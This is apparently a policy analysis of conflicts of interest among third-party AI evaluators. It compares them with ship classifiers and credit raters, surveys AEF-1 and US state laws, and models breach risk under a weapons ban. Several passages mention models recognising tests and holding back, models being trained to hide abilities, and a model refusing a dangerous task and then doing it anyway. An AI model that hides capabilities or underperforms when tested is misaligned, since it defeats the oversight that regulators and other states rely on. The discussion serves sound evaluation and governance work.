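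French courts convicted the classification society RINA over the Erika oil spill, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping in New York over the Prestige oil spill and lost, because an appeals court found no evidence that the society had acted recklessly. Spain was not the ship's flag state, so it had relied on an inspector it had neither chosen nor hired.

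The EU has regulated classification societies since 1994. It tightened the rules after the Erika sank and replaced them in 2009 as part of a wider package that followed the sinking of the Prestige. Under Regulation 391/2009, shipowners and shipbuilders may not control a recognised society, and the society may not depend substantially on one company for its revenue. It also may not inspect a ship if it has business, personal or family links to the owner. The ban on business links can't cover the ordinary inspection fee, because that would prohibit every inspection.

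The EU therefore accepted that the industry would pay its own inspectors, but tried to stop any single owner from having too much influence. This works better in shipping than it would in AI, because a large society has thousands of customers and can lose one without much harm. Irregular's known clients include only four frontier developers, and neither it nor Apollo Research publishes the share of its income that comes from each client. A limit on dependence would force testers to reveal those shares, at least to the government, and some testers might exceed the limit.

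The regulation also covers owners who switch societies to avoid repairs. The old society has to give the new one the ship's full history, and the new one can't issue certificates until the owner has dealt with overdue inspections and repairs. No comparable public rule applies when an AI developer changes testers. A developer that disliked a tester's finding could hire another without passing on the first one's results.

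The European Commission must assess each recognised society at least every two years, together with the member state that proposed it. The Commission can fine a society or withdraw its recognition, so the societies answer to someone other than their customers. The UK has kept these rules since leaving the EU and relies on them to meet the IMO's code, according to its *MSN 1672 Amendment 4*.

### Inspections by other countries

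The strongest check comes from the countries that ships visit. A port state can send its own inspectors aboard a foreign ship. They normally accept valid certificates, but they can look further if they have clear grounds to think the ship does not match its papers. If they find serious defects, they can detain the ship until the owner has them repaired, and each day of detention costs the owner money. These inspectors work for neither the flag state nor the owner, and a substandard ship could pollute their own coast.

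Port states in the Paris MoU also record their inspections in a common database and publish rankings based on several years of results. They have long sorted flags into white, grey and black lists, and they rate the societies too. A ship with a poorly rated flag or society is more likely to be inspected often, while one with a good record can go much longer between inspections. Owners therefore have a commercial reason to avoid a lenient society, which partly offsets the temptation to look for one.

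This is a much better test of a certifier than a declaration of independence. If inspectors keep finding defects in ships that the society approved, its rating falls, whether the cause was bias, carelessness or too few staff. Nobody has to decide whether the society's fees influenced a particular inspection.

European port inspections, in place since 1982, still missed the tankers Erika and Prestige. An inspector who spends a few hours aboard a loaded tanker can see little of the steel inside its tanks. Inspectors also can't routinely board passing ships, and the Prestige was sailing past Spain without calling there.

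AI models are harder to check in this way. A foreign institute can test a publicly available model, as METR did with Chinese models without their developers' help, and a government can restrict a model it considers dangerous. But the public version usually has its safeguards on. Other countries can't inspect the version without safeguards, or the models a company uses only internally, unless the developer or its government agrees.

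Rankings of contractors would also be less reliable. Port authorities can compare societies because they inspect thousands of ships a year against detailed standards, and inspectors in any port would count a corroded frame as a defect. Frontier developers release only a few models a year, and two competent testers can get different results from the same model. If a second country's test contradicted a contractor's finding, governments would have to work out whether the contractor had been lenient or the second tester had tried harder.

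## Disclosure rules and firewalls for AI evaluators

AI evaluators work under few outside rules. The European Commission has an independence rule for the experts it appoints, but otherwise the main standard for evaluators' independence comes from evaluators themselves. US states began to pass laws on AI auditors only in 2026. Ship classification societies, by contrast, work under treaties and EU law, and port inspectors catch some of their mistakes.

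### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of organisations that test AI models or work on how to test them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, founded and chairs it. In December 2025 the Forum released AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist. It sets rules for evaluation contractors, and staff from three of them, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, helped write it. These staff know what developers will accept, but they had little reason to write a rule that their own employers would fail.

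Kalkar and colleagues cite AEF-1 for two complaints about access: developers withhold information about how they built a model and give evaluators very little time. A standard for evaluators can require them to refuse a test on bad terms, but it can't make developers offer better terms.

AEF-1's clearest conflict-of-interest rule bars anyone who directly owns equity in a company, or whose immediate family member does, from taking part in that company's evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a blog post highly critical of the Forum, Bak-Coleman (2026) lists ties he thinks the standard misses. AEF-1's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose that a competitor owns it, but AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. Donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI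 companies.

Bak-Coleman illustrates this with a hypothetical family. A brother and sister found an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. AEF-1 would disqualify him because of his sister's shares if "immediate family" includes siblings, though some professions limit the term to spouses and dependants. But the job offer exposes a gap in AEF-1, as METR's case suggests, and so does the charity's money, because evaluators that rely on donations rarely publish what their donors own.

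Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. No voluntary standard could, so the remedy has to be in the developer's contract. For joint testing and access programmes, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* suggests written terms that last several years and state how renewal works. An evaluator with three years of guaranteed access could publish an embarrassing report in the first year and still test the next model, though the pressure would return as the contract neared its end.

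After Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum went further on analytic autonomy in a September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings, access and the broader terms of the work. It also calls on developers to embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with company staff. Under its conditions, developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or pay it based on its findings.

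The condition on other business is the most demanding, and much depends on how "significant" is interpreted. METR would easily meet it. SecureBio licenses tests to developers and Irregular helps train their models, so both would have to argue that this work is minor or give it up before they could embed staff with those clients.

Evaluators with full editorial control may still withhold some information. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain why they ran a test and which contexts its results apply to. According to UK AISI's summary, the post argues for maximum transparency but accepts "selective disclosure", which means withholding details of weapons tests, cyber data sets and ways around safeguards. Kalkar and colleagues propose deciding in advance who sees what. The company and an oversight body would get the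 full report, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. A developer then could not hide a bad result by calling it confidential, because a regulator would already have it.

It is unclear how widely evaluators apply AEF-1. The Forum has twelve members, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), and its letter has more than 200 signatories, but signing a letter to developers does not bind an evaluator to a checklist. No outside body appears to check compliance. Kalkar and colleagues write that the criteria and institutions needed to certify AI evaluators do not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Until one exists, readers have to check compliance themselves,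 using only what each report contains.

### What evaluation reports disclose

Evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 contained very little on this subject. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored how thoroughly 20 reports on advanced models described their evaluation process. Some of the reports were by developers and some by outside testers. A report got 2 for full information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. One topic, "integrity", covered how the company or institute chose its testers, how it paid them and what conflicts they had.

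The average score for integrity was 0.15 out of 2, the lowest of any topic. Only three reports, all from developers, scored above zero, and each got a 1. Two were Google papers on Gemini, and the third was Cohere's paper on its Aya model. Even these mostly described the terms for people who took the tests as a human comparison, not for the testers. The seven reports in the sample by METR, Apollo Research and the UK and US government institutes all scored zero.

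That result is too harsh on the evaluators in one respect, because Staufer and colleagues scored only what was in each report, so a funding policy elsewhere on METR's website would not have counted. But a reader who sees a test result in a news story or a system card is unlikely to look for the policy. METR's own guidance was one of only eight documents, out of 21 laws, standards and company policies, that asked for this kind of disclosure, yet none of METR's three reports in the sample included it. METR's 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack was a large improvement because it described free credits and redactions.

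Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card", a structured section that would accompany every report. It would cover who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Each entry would come with its justification, assumptions and limitations. One of the ten specialists they interviewed suggested that reports leave this information out because testers are short of time or think the technical details alone show that the work is good.

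A card could contain false statements that outsiders could not detect, such as a description of a large client as a small one. Still, a false statement in a signed report is easier to punish than silence, as McKinsey's settlement over its written promise to the FDA suggests.

### State laws and the White House accord

Lawmakers often call AI auditors "independent verification organizations", meaning licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues compared the US laws and bills that would create or use them. The state laws in the table come from that comparison, and the White House accord of 29 September comes from NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

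| Rule | What it does | What it asks of the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Lets organisations seek official designation; developers need not use them | "Expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a public register of AI auditors | Registration by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to have an annual audit from 2028 | To be "competent" and "financially independent" |
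| White House accord | Six companies pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | To be "independent" |

Of these rules, only Illinois's requires developers to hire an auditor, but Kalkar and colleagues' comparison lists no body that approves auditors there. California's Government Operations Agency does approve auditors, although the state requires no audits. An auditor in Illinois might therefore cite a California designation as evidence of its independence.

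The comparison of the three state laws mentions no limit on an auditor's other clients and no cooling-off period before an auditor can join a company it has examined. Such limits could appear in the detailed provisions or in rules that the agencies write later. The Illinois phrase "financially independent" matters most for fees, and it could mean several things. If audit fees counted, no auditor hired by a developer could qualify, so the phrase probably refers to other ties, which could include shares, consulting work or dependence on one client for most of an auditor's income. Kalkar and colleagues describe the requirement as independence from frontier companies generally, which could also cover money from rivals. Apollo would have more to explain than METR because it works for several developers.

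California Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of the state's laws, noted that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit.

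Connecticut has a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. A company that passes can use the result in its defence in civil cases, which gives it another reason to want a lenient verifier. Ohio's bill would go further by letting the state revoke the licence of a verifier whose independence is compromised.

Two proposals in Congress, neither of which is law, would set up federal licensing. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, licensed organisations would assess the largest developers every six months. A separate draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license the auditors. CAISI also buys tests from contractors such as SecureBio, so it could be licensing its own suppliers. The draft would protect auditors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would encourage organisations to take on a risky job but also remove a penalty for carelessness.

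The accord is voluntary, and its use of the word "independent" resolves little by itself. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had yet settled who would fund the evaluators, what access they would get or whom they would report to. Evaluators also need a company's staff to speak freely with them. Within weeks of backing the idea of embedded evaluators, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

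### Barriers between clients

A contractor that works for both a government and a developer can assign different people to each, with separate files and managers. The McKinsey case suggests that the contract should name the people and the dates. Many evaluators have too few specialists to separate them this way. Kalkar and colleagues would let several organisations share a job, as long as one of them remained accountable for it. A government could then give the sensitive part to a partner with no developer clients, though someone would still have to check every partner's contracts.

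Separate test sets address leaks more directly. A contractor writes one set of questions for use only by the government, which runs them without letting the developer record them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on outside access has focused on protecting the developer's secrets, while evaluators also need privacy from the developer. Without that privacy, outsiders can't fully trust the results.

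Writing two sets of questions costs more than writing one, and the writers will remember both. A government can reduce the risk from what they remember by holding the questions itself and replacing them regularly. The US standards agency NIST has started a programme that tests models on blind data sets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If the agency chose the final questions from a much larger pool, even the pool's writers would not know which ones a model would face.

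Recusal applies to individuals, and AEF-1's rule on shares would exclude many former employees of AI companies. They are often the people best able to test a model, and they may be unable to sell their shares quickly. An evaluator could let them advise on methods but keep them away from the findings. The lead auditor, who signs the report and decides how to word its conclusion, could face a stricter limit that also covers indirect holdings, recent consulting and job offers. A strict rule is also easier to enforce for one person than for everyone. But it would miss a junior tester who quietly put little effort into elicitation, so the lead auditor would need to review the transcripts as well as the scores.

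Rotation limits how long the same people examine the same company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends it to guard against familiarity bias and capture, in which an evaluator gradually adopts the company's point of view. But Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between model releases at leading labs at about two months, so an evaluator limited to three assessments in a row would have to leave after about six months, perhaps just as it had learned how the company's systems worked. Keeping the same organisation and replacing one or two people at a time would preserve more of that knowledge, but it would not help if the organisation itself was afraid of losing the client.

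Kalkar and colleagues also want to stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They borrow the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The ban would affect Irregular, which recommends safeguards after its tests, and Apollo, which is helping OpenAI strengthen its monitoring.

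An evaluator who has just broken a safeguard often knows best how to fix it, so banning evaluators from fixing the problems they find could leave models less safe for a while. Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluator describe the problem and the evidence that would show the company had fixed it. The company could then make the repair itself or hire another firm. This keeps most of the benefit of the evaluator's knowledge, although a second firm would have to learn things the evaluator already knew.

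Even with these barriers, evaluators and developers' staff often know one another socially and think about AI risk in similar ways. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this produces a "monoculture". They say more research is needed on how to detect ideological conflicts, which don't appear on a declaration of interests.

### Who pays and who chooses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and many securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger when AI developers choose and pay their evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, treats outside testing as optional. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members use such assessments "where appropriate".

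A pooled fund would keep evaluators from depending on a single developer for money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. This would not require a new law. But evaluators would then depend on the industry as a whole, and developers could stop contributing if they were unhappy with the fund's work. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on online content, is a voluntary arrangement that partly addresses this problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, so it could not easily punish the board for a ruling by cutting its funding, though the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

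Kalkar and colleagues prefer a fund that companies must pay into by law. A separate administrator would collect the money, choose evaluators and pay them, and neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund. Evaluators would submit a test plan with their bids. The administrator would first check their skills and security, then compare prices only among those that qualified. It would pay evaluators for each agreed stage of work they completed, whatever they found, with no bonus for finding more failures.

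This would require a law and several new institutions. It would also make the administrator the main customer for evaluations, so evaluators might try to please it instead of developers. That seems preferable, since the administrator would not be selling models. But an administrator under political pressure to keep tests short and cheap could weaken them across the whole industry at once. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a public body approve the administrator's budget and that outside auditors check its accounts every year.

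If a government paid for the tests itself, as AISI and CAISI do when they hire contractors, developers would have no control over the fee. But taxpayers would cover the cost of checking some of the world's richest companies, and the budget could shrink after an election. The US drug regulator has used a mixed system since 1992, in which drug companies pay fees that help fund its reviews and the agency decides which drugs to approve. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US government and carmakers. Separate committees choose and review its research, so neither funder judges the results.

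If a third party assigns the evaluator, the developer can't shop around for one, even if it still pays for the evaluation. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can already order a firm to pay for an outside review and can appoint the reviewer itself. Kalkar and colleagues would let a developer object to an assigned evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but not choose the replacement.

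Developers would reply that an unfamiliar evaluator is a security risk and needs time to learn their systems. The point about time has some force, because at one release every two months, five developers would produce about 30 models a year, and few organisations can test any of them for weapons risks. The administrator would often have only two or three evaluators to choose from. Even so, choosing between two by lot would stop a developer from rewarding the one it preferred. Assignment also needs a legal right of access, because a developer that admits testers voluntarily can refuse the one it is sent.

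### What the rules cost small evaluators

Every barrier described here has a fixed cost. One full-time compliance officer would add about 2% to Irregular's staff but a negligible share to Accenture's. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, vetting staff and escorting them around a company's premises raises costs and slows the work. Rotating staff adds to both problems, because each new person needs clearance. Staufer and colleagues concede that even fuller reporting could be difficult for small organisations and when tests are urgent.

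Strict rules could therefore push the work towards large consultancies, which can afford separate teams but tend to have far more clients to keep apart. Such rules might exclude specialists with few outside ties, even if those were the evaluators the government wanted.

Kalkar and colleagues propose scaling the requirements to an evaluator's size. A small evaluator could provide detailed written procedures and declarations of interest instead of hiring a compliance department, and the pooled fund would reserve grants for training, shared methods and new entrants. But small evaluators are also the most likely to have the same person work for a ministry one month and a developer the next. Relaxing paperwork rules, such as requirements for long policy manuals, would do the least harm. A ten-person firm could list every client, and the share of income each provides, in an afternoon.

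## Whether contractor conflicts weaken a state's certification

A contractor's client list would be most useful to a government that did not hire the contractor. Suppose states agree to ban AI help with weapons, and one of them certifies that its developers comply, based on tests by a contractor that also works for those developers. Another state that receives the certificate can't question the contractor, so it has to guess how much the contractor's work for the developers matters. A rough calculation suggests that a conflict could more than triple the chance of a breach that remains despite the certificate, but that the certifying state's own dishonesty could do at least as much harm.

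### The arrangements compared

| Contractor | Who pays | Who owns the tests | What is public | What separates the roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Four developers; the UK government until 2025 | Unclear | Names of the four developers, but no fees | Nothing known |
| Faculty | The UK government, OpenAI and now Anthropic | AISI under one contract, with a licence for Faculty | Some clients, but no fees from developers | AISI can refuse to let Faculty reuse the work |
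| SecureBio | Developers, the US government, the EU and donors | SecureBio, which licenses them to developers | Kinds of work and some clients, but no fees from developers | Private holdout set; no pay that depends on results |
| The European Commission's weapons-risk consortium | The EU | New tests are private to the Commission; SecureBio's existing ones are not | Members, but not their developer clients | A check of recent contracts before an official evaluation |
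| METR | Donors and public bodies; developers give free tokens | METR designs its own | Many donors, but not the amount each gives | No money from developers; limits on which staff know what |
| Apollo Research | Developers, at market price, and investors | Apollo | Pricing policy and main investors, but no fees | No pay that depends on results; staff with a financial interest step aside |
| McKinsey | The FDA and Purdue | None, since it sold advice | Vague references to work for drug companies | A promised gap, typically two years, for some staff |
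| Ship classification societies | Shipowners | The societies own their standards; treaties set other rules | Who pays, and how the ships do in port inspections | EU limits on owners' influence; inspections by other countries |

No AI tester that developers pay publishes what share of its income comes from each developer, the figure another state would most want. Shipping is the only case in which outsiders routinely check the contractor's work, because port inspectors board ships that classification societies have approved.

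SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 did not mention payment, but a staff member has since written that OpenAI covered the costs. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business and has almost the same board as that business, has also given SecureBio $17.2 million. The division that receives this money watches for disease outbreaks and has separate leaders and a separate budget from the division that tests models.

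Anthropic will pay for Faculty staff to work inside the company and test its safeguards, CNBC reported, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Faculty's owner, Accenture, also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. Faculty had earlier mapped the defences of closed AI systems for AISI, so its staff may know both what a government worries about and what Anthropic does.

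### How a conflict could bias each step

A contractor that wanted to keep a developer's business could assume a weak attacker in its tests, or leave out a route to a weapon that the model handles well. This is only an inference. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, planned misuse tests for AISI in 2024 while it was seeking work from developers, but nobody has reported that it left anything out.

The contractor could also pick tasks that the model is likely to fail, or let the developer see the questions, though none of the cases includes a proven leak. There is better evidence that developers narrow tests by limiting access. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model, NPR reported, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but it got four. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, suggests that an independent assessment often needs at least 20.

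Bias would be hardest to detect in elicitation, because a tester who stops trying early leaves little trace. No public case shows a contractor doing this to please a client, but the effect could be large. If SecureBio had tested only the release version of GPT-5.6 Sol on its DNA-screening task, its report would have been accurate but would have made the model look much safer.

Testers also choose how to add up the scores. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, refused more than 90% of the questions in a test on high-risk human pathogens but beat GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, so it looks stronger than GPT-5.5 if the tester leaves out refusals and far weaker if the tester counts them as wrong answers. SecureBio explained the difference. A biased tester could report only the version that suited its client, though there is no evidence that any has. It could also recommend a lenient threshold.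 This would be a more serious risk under a ban than in today's tests, because the threshold would decide whether a state was in breach.

The clearest evidence of bias is in how findings are worded. The Hugging Face investigators admitted that concern about their relationships with companies had affected their drafting. Developers' influence over publication is also well documented. For example, OpenAI limited what the same investigators could quote, and Irregular did not say how many clients were affected.

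Nobody has documented a contractor passing a model that it had reason to fail, which is the effect that matters most to another state. The lack of documented cases is weak reassurance, because proving one would require a second, better test of the same model or the contractor's internal messages. In McKinsey's case, investigators got the company's internal messages years after the work.

### What a pass is worth to another state

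The other state can judge how much a conflict matters by estimating how likely a breach still is after a model passes its tests. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured how often today's tests miss a dangerous model.

Suppose the other state initially puts the chance that any given model breaches the ban at 20%. The test catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of models that comply. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 breach the ban and 800 comply. The test passes 20 of the 200 and 760 of the 800. Of the 780 models that pass, 20 are in breach, or 2.6%.

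Now suppose a conflict of interest makes the contractor less thorough, so that it catches only 60% of breaches. It passes 80 breaching models instead of 20, so 9.5% of the 840 models that pass are in breach.

In general, the probability of a breach after a clean test result is p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)), where p is the probability of a breach before the test, s is the share of breaches the test catches and f is the false-alarm rate. The table applies this formula to several arrangements.

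| Tests the model has passed | Chance that it still breaches the ban |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One test that catches 90% of breaches | 2.6% |
| One test, with a conflict that cuts this to 60% | 9.5% |
| One test, with an even chance that a conflict has cut it to 60% | 6.2% |
| Two tests by one contractor with the same questions, each catching 90% | 2.6% |
| Two tests with independent errors, each catching 90% | 0.3% |
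| Two tests with independent errors, one catching 60% and the other 90% | 1.1% |

Even an honest contractor's certification is weaker if the other state can't tell that the contractor is honest. If that state sees an even chance of a conflict, a pass leaves it with a 6.2% chance of a breach, compared with 2.6% if it knew there was no conflict.

A second test helps only if it fails for different reasons. If the two tests' errors are independent, two of the 200 breaching models pass both, along with 722 of the 800 that comply, so 0.3% of the models that pass are in breach. If the same contractor asks the same questions again, it will probably miss the same 20 models, and the second test adds nothing. Real tests would fall in between. If the second test missed half of the breaches the first missed, the figure would be about 1.4%.

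A clean second test also makes up for a conflicted first one. A 60% test followed by an independent 90% test leaves a 1.1% chance of breach, which is lower than after one clean test alone. The other state may therefore gain more by adding a second tester than by trying to remove every conflict from the first.

The initial suspicion matters as much as the conflict. A state that saw a 50% chance of a breach would still see a 9.5% chance after a model passed a clean test, the same as a state that started at 20% and relied on a conflicted test. Rival governments are likely to start with high suspicion. The risk also accumulates, because a certificate would cover every developer in the country. If ten models each started at 20% and passed a clean test, and their risks were unrelated, there would be a 23% chance that at least one was in breach. With the conflicted test, the chance would be 63%.

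The 0.3% figure is optimistic even for two honest testers in different countries, because some errors come from the model. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned, according to NPR, that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test them. If a model recognises a test and holds back, both testers may pass the model.

Governments could replace the invented figures with rough measurements. Thurnherr and colleagues note that people can prompt or train a model to hide an ability. A government could train a model to hide a harmless skill, mix that model in with ordinary ones and see how often each contractor found the skill. The result would not carry over exactly to weapons-related abilities, since a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. But if contractors with large developer clients found the hidden skill less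 often, the government would have its first direct evidence that the conflict affects results.

### Scarce experts and comparable results

Defenders of shared contractors argue that governments have little choice. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* found only two outside sources of results for GPT-5.6 at the time of its preview, SecureBio and METR, and METR's evaluation was inconclusive. A state that refused to rely on SecureBio would have had no independent evidence about the model's biological abilities.

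Many experts also have unavoidable personal ties to developers. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* concludes that excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer would be impractical and undesirable, and prefers that conflicts be disclosed and managed.

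The cases mostly support this argument. AISI's early suppliers had useful skills because they had worked with developers, and SecureBio's questions are hard to replace. But the shortage varied by field. AISI had 18 bidders for its cyber and autonomy contract in 2025. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance, so secrecy excludes fewer experts than it might seem to. Funding is also growing. METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC.

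Developers cause part of the shortage because they decide which testers get access to their models and for how long. Daniel Kokotajlo, Apollo's independent director, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A new testing firm with excellent biologists would not help another state if no developer gave it access to a model. A treaty could require developers to give access, which would ease the shortage more than relaxing the rule on conflicts.

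The second part of the argument is that shared contractors make results comparable. When the US institute chose the data company Scale AI as its first outside evaluator in 2025, the company promised in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. It also argued that governments would otherwise need costly testing operations of their own. Shared testing would avoid a lot of duplicated work and let governments compare an American model with a French one on the same questions.

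For certification, though, a shared result is still only one test. Ten governments that relied on the same Scale report would be no better protected against its mistakes than one. Governments could end up sharing a test without planning to, since SecureBio works for both the US government and the European Commission. If the United States certified OpenAI's models with SecureBio's virology questions and the Commission checked the certificate with the same questions, the chance of error after two passes would appear to be 0.3% but would be much closer to 2.6%. States could get both comparable results and independent checks by using one common test for comparisons and separate private tests for certification.

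### Whether the money discredits the findings

Critics reply that nobody should trust a finding from a contractor that needs the developer's business. In a CNBC interview, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Thurnherr and colleagues also worry that third parties may produce favourable assessments because they depend on AI companies for continued business.

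SecureBio's record is the best evidence against a strong version of this view, since it suggests that a contractor can take a developer's money and publish findings that embarrass the developer. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report described how the model sometimes refused a task with dangerous uses and then did part or all of it anyway. OpenAI had covered the costs, and the OpenAI Foundation was still deciding on the grant to SecureBio's other division. SecureBio then published the poor refusal rate of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

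Two reports from one contractor don't prove that payment is harmless. SecureBio might have worded them more sharply for a client it didn't need, and outsiders couldn't tell. The evidence is less reassuring for Irregular, which has published much less about its dealings with developers and wrote a misleading account of its failures while Google was still silent. Irregular's investors expect growth, and most of it is likely to come from the company's four known developer clients.

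Payment is also a poor guide to how much pressure a tester faces, since METR takes no fees but needs access to developers' unreleased models as much as Apollo does. A state that accepted certificates only from unpaid testers would exclude Apollo and perhaps SecureBio, but the pressure that METR's staff have described would remain.

It is also unclear whether a financial tie makes an evaluator too lenient or too alarmist. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that evaluators gain attention from frightening results, and that developers can gain too, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. If these incentives raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, the chance that a passed model had breached the ban would be 2.9%, almost the same as before. But the chance that a failed model had really breached it would drop from 82% to 60%, and an accused state would have a good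 argument that the tester was exaggerating.

A ban would give developers far more reason to pressure their testers than they have had in any of the AI cases so far. Leicht complains that developers release models whatever the evaluators find, so an alarming result does them little harm. Under a ban, one finding could take a model off the market and put a government in breach of a treaty. SecureBio was willing to publish bad news in 2026, which is encouraging, but contractors might behave differently if much more depended on the result.

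### The certifying state's own interest

Sceptics think the debate about contractors concerns the wrong party, because a government that certifies its own developers wants them to succeed and may want the banned abilities for its own armed forces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats well-resourced states as the main threat to such agreements and argues that other countries must be able to verify compliance instead of taking it on trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that they would insist on verification because a state that restrained itself alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage.

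The same calculation supports the sceptics. Suppose the contractor is honest and catches 90% of breaches, but the state hides half of the failures and certifies those models anyway. Out of 1,000 models, it certifies 110 that breach the ban and 780 that comply. So 12.4% of certified models are in breach, compared with 9.5% when the contractor is conflicted. Hiding only about a third of the failures would do as much damage as the conflict does.

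Hiring a second contractor barely helps if the same state receives both reports. If that state hides half of the failures, adding a second independent test lowers the other state's estimate only from 12.4% to 11.7%. If it hid every failure, its certificate would be worthless and the other state's estimate would return to 20%.

The US government's conduct in 2026 gives mixed evidence about whether it would fail an American model. According to CNBC, President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and indicated that he would let companies regulate themselves. Other states would reasonably doubt that his administration would fail one of their models. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted a wide release but began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The government was therefore willing to slow down a leading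 American company, but it did so to manage a risk to the United States. Publicly admitting that an American model broke a treaty would be much harder.

Other governments have been more open about bad news, as AISI was about its own test failure in July 2026. By contrast, the Erika and the Prestige both held valid certificates from their flag states when they sank. The FDA defended its reliance on contractors' own disclosures even after it learned about McKinsey. This could happen without corruption, because the flag states and the FDA had delegated the work and did not much want to discover that it was bad.

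If a state wants to hide a failure, an honest contractor can embarrass it by resigning, refusing to sign or speaking to another client. But when the contractor depends on both the government and its developers, nobody in the arrangement wants the failure disclosed. A firm that works for several governments has some reason not to lie for one of them, because the others could stop hiring it. A contractor's foreign government clients may therefore reassure another state more than its independence from developers does.

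If a state is dishonest, its own bias is a larger problem than its contractor's conflict of interest. If it is honest but short of experts, as Britain was in 2023, the contractor's conflict becomes the main risk, because the state can't easily tell when the contractor has been lenient. Another state usually won't know which is the case, so it has reason to demand safeguards against both.

### What another state could demand

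Disclosure of the contract is the easiest demand to meet. The other state would ask for the contractor's clients, the share of income from each, who chose the dates and scope, and who could edit the report. Some evaluators already make disclosures under AEF-1 that cover much of this. SecureBio's disclosure about Astra showed that OpenAI had given it four days, and outsiders can judge the quality of the test better from that than from a general promise of independence.

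The certificate should also identify exactly what the contractor tested. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, settings and uses that the evaluator examined, and that the evaluator should look again when the developer updates the model. Otherwise, a state could certify a model in March and let the developer release a more capable version under the same name in June.

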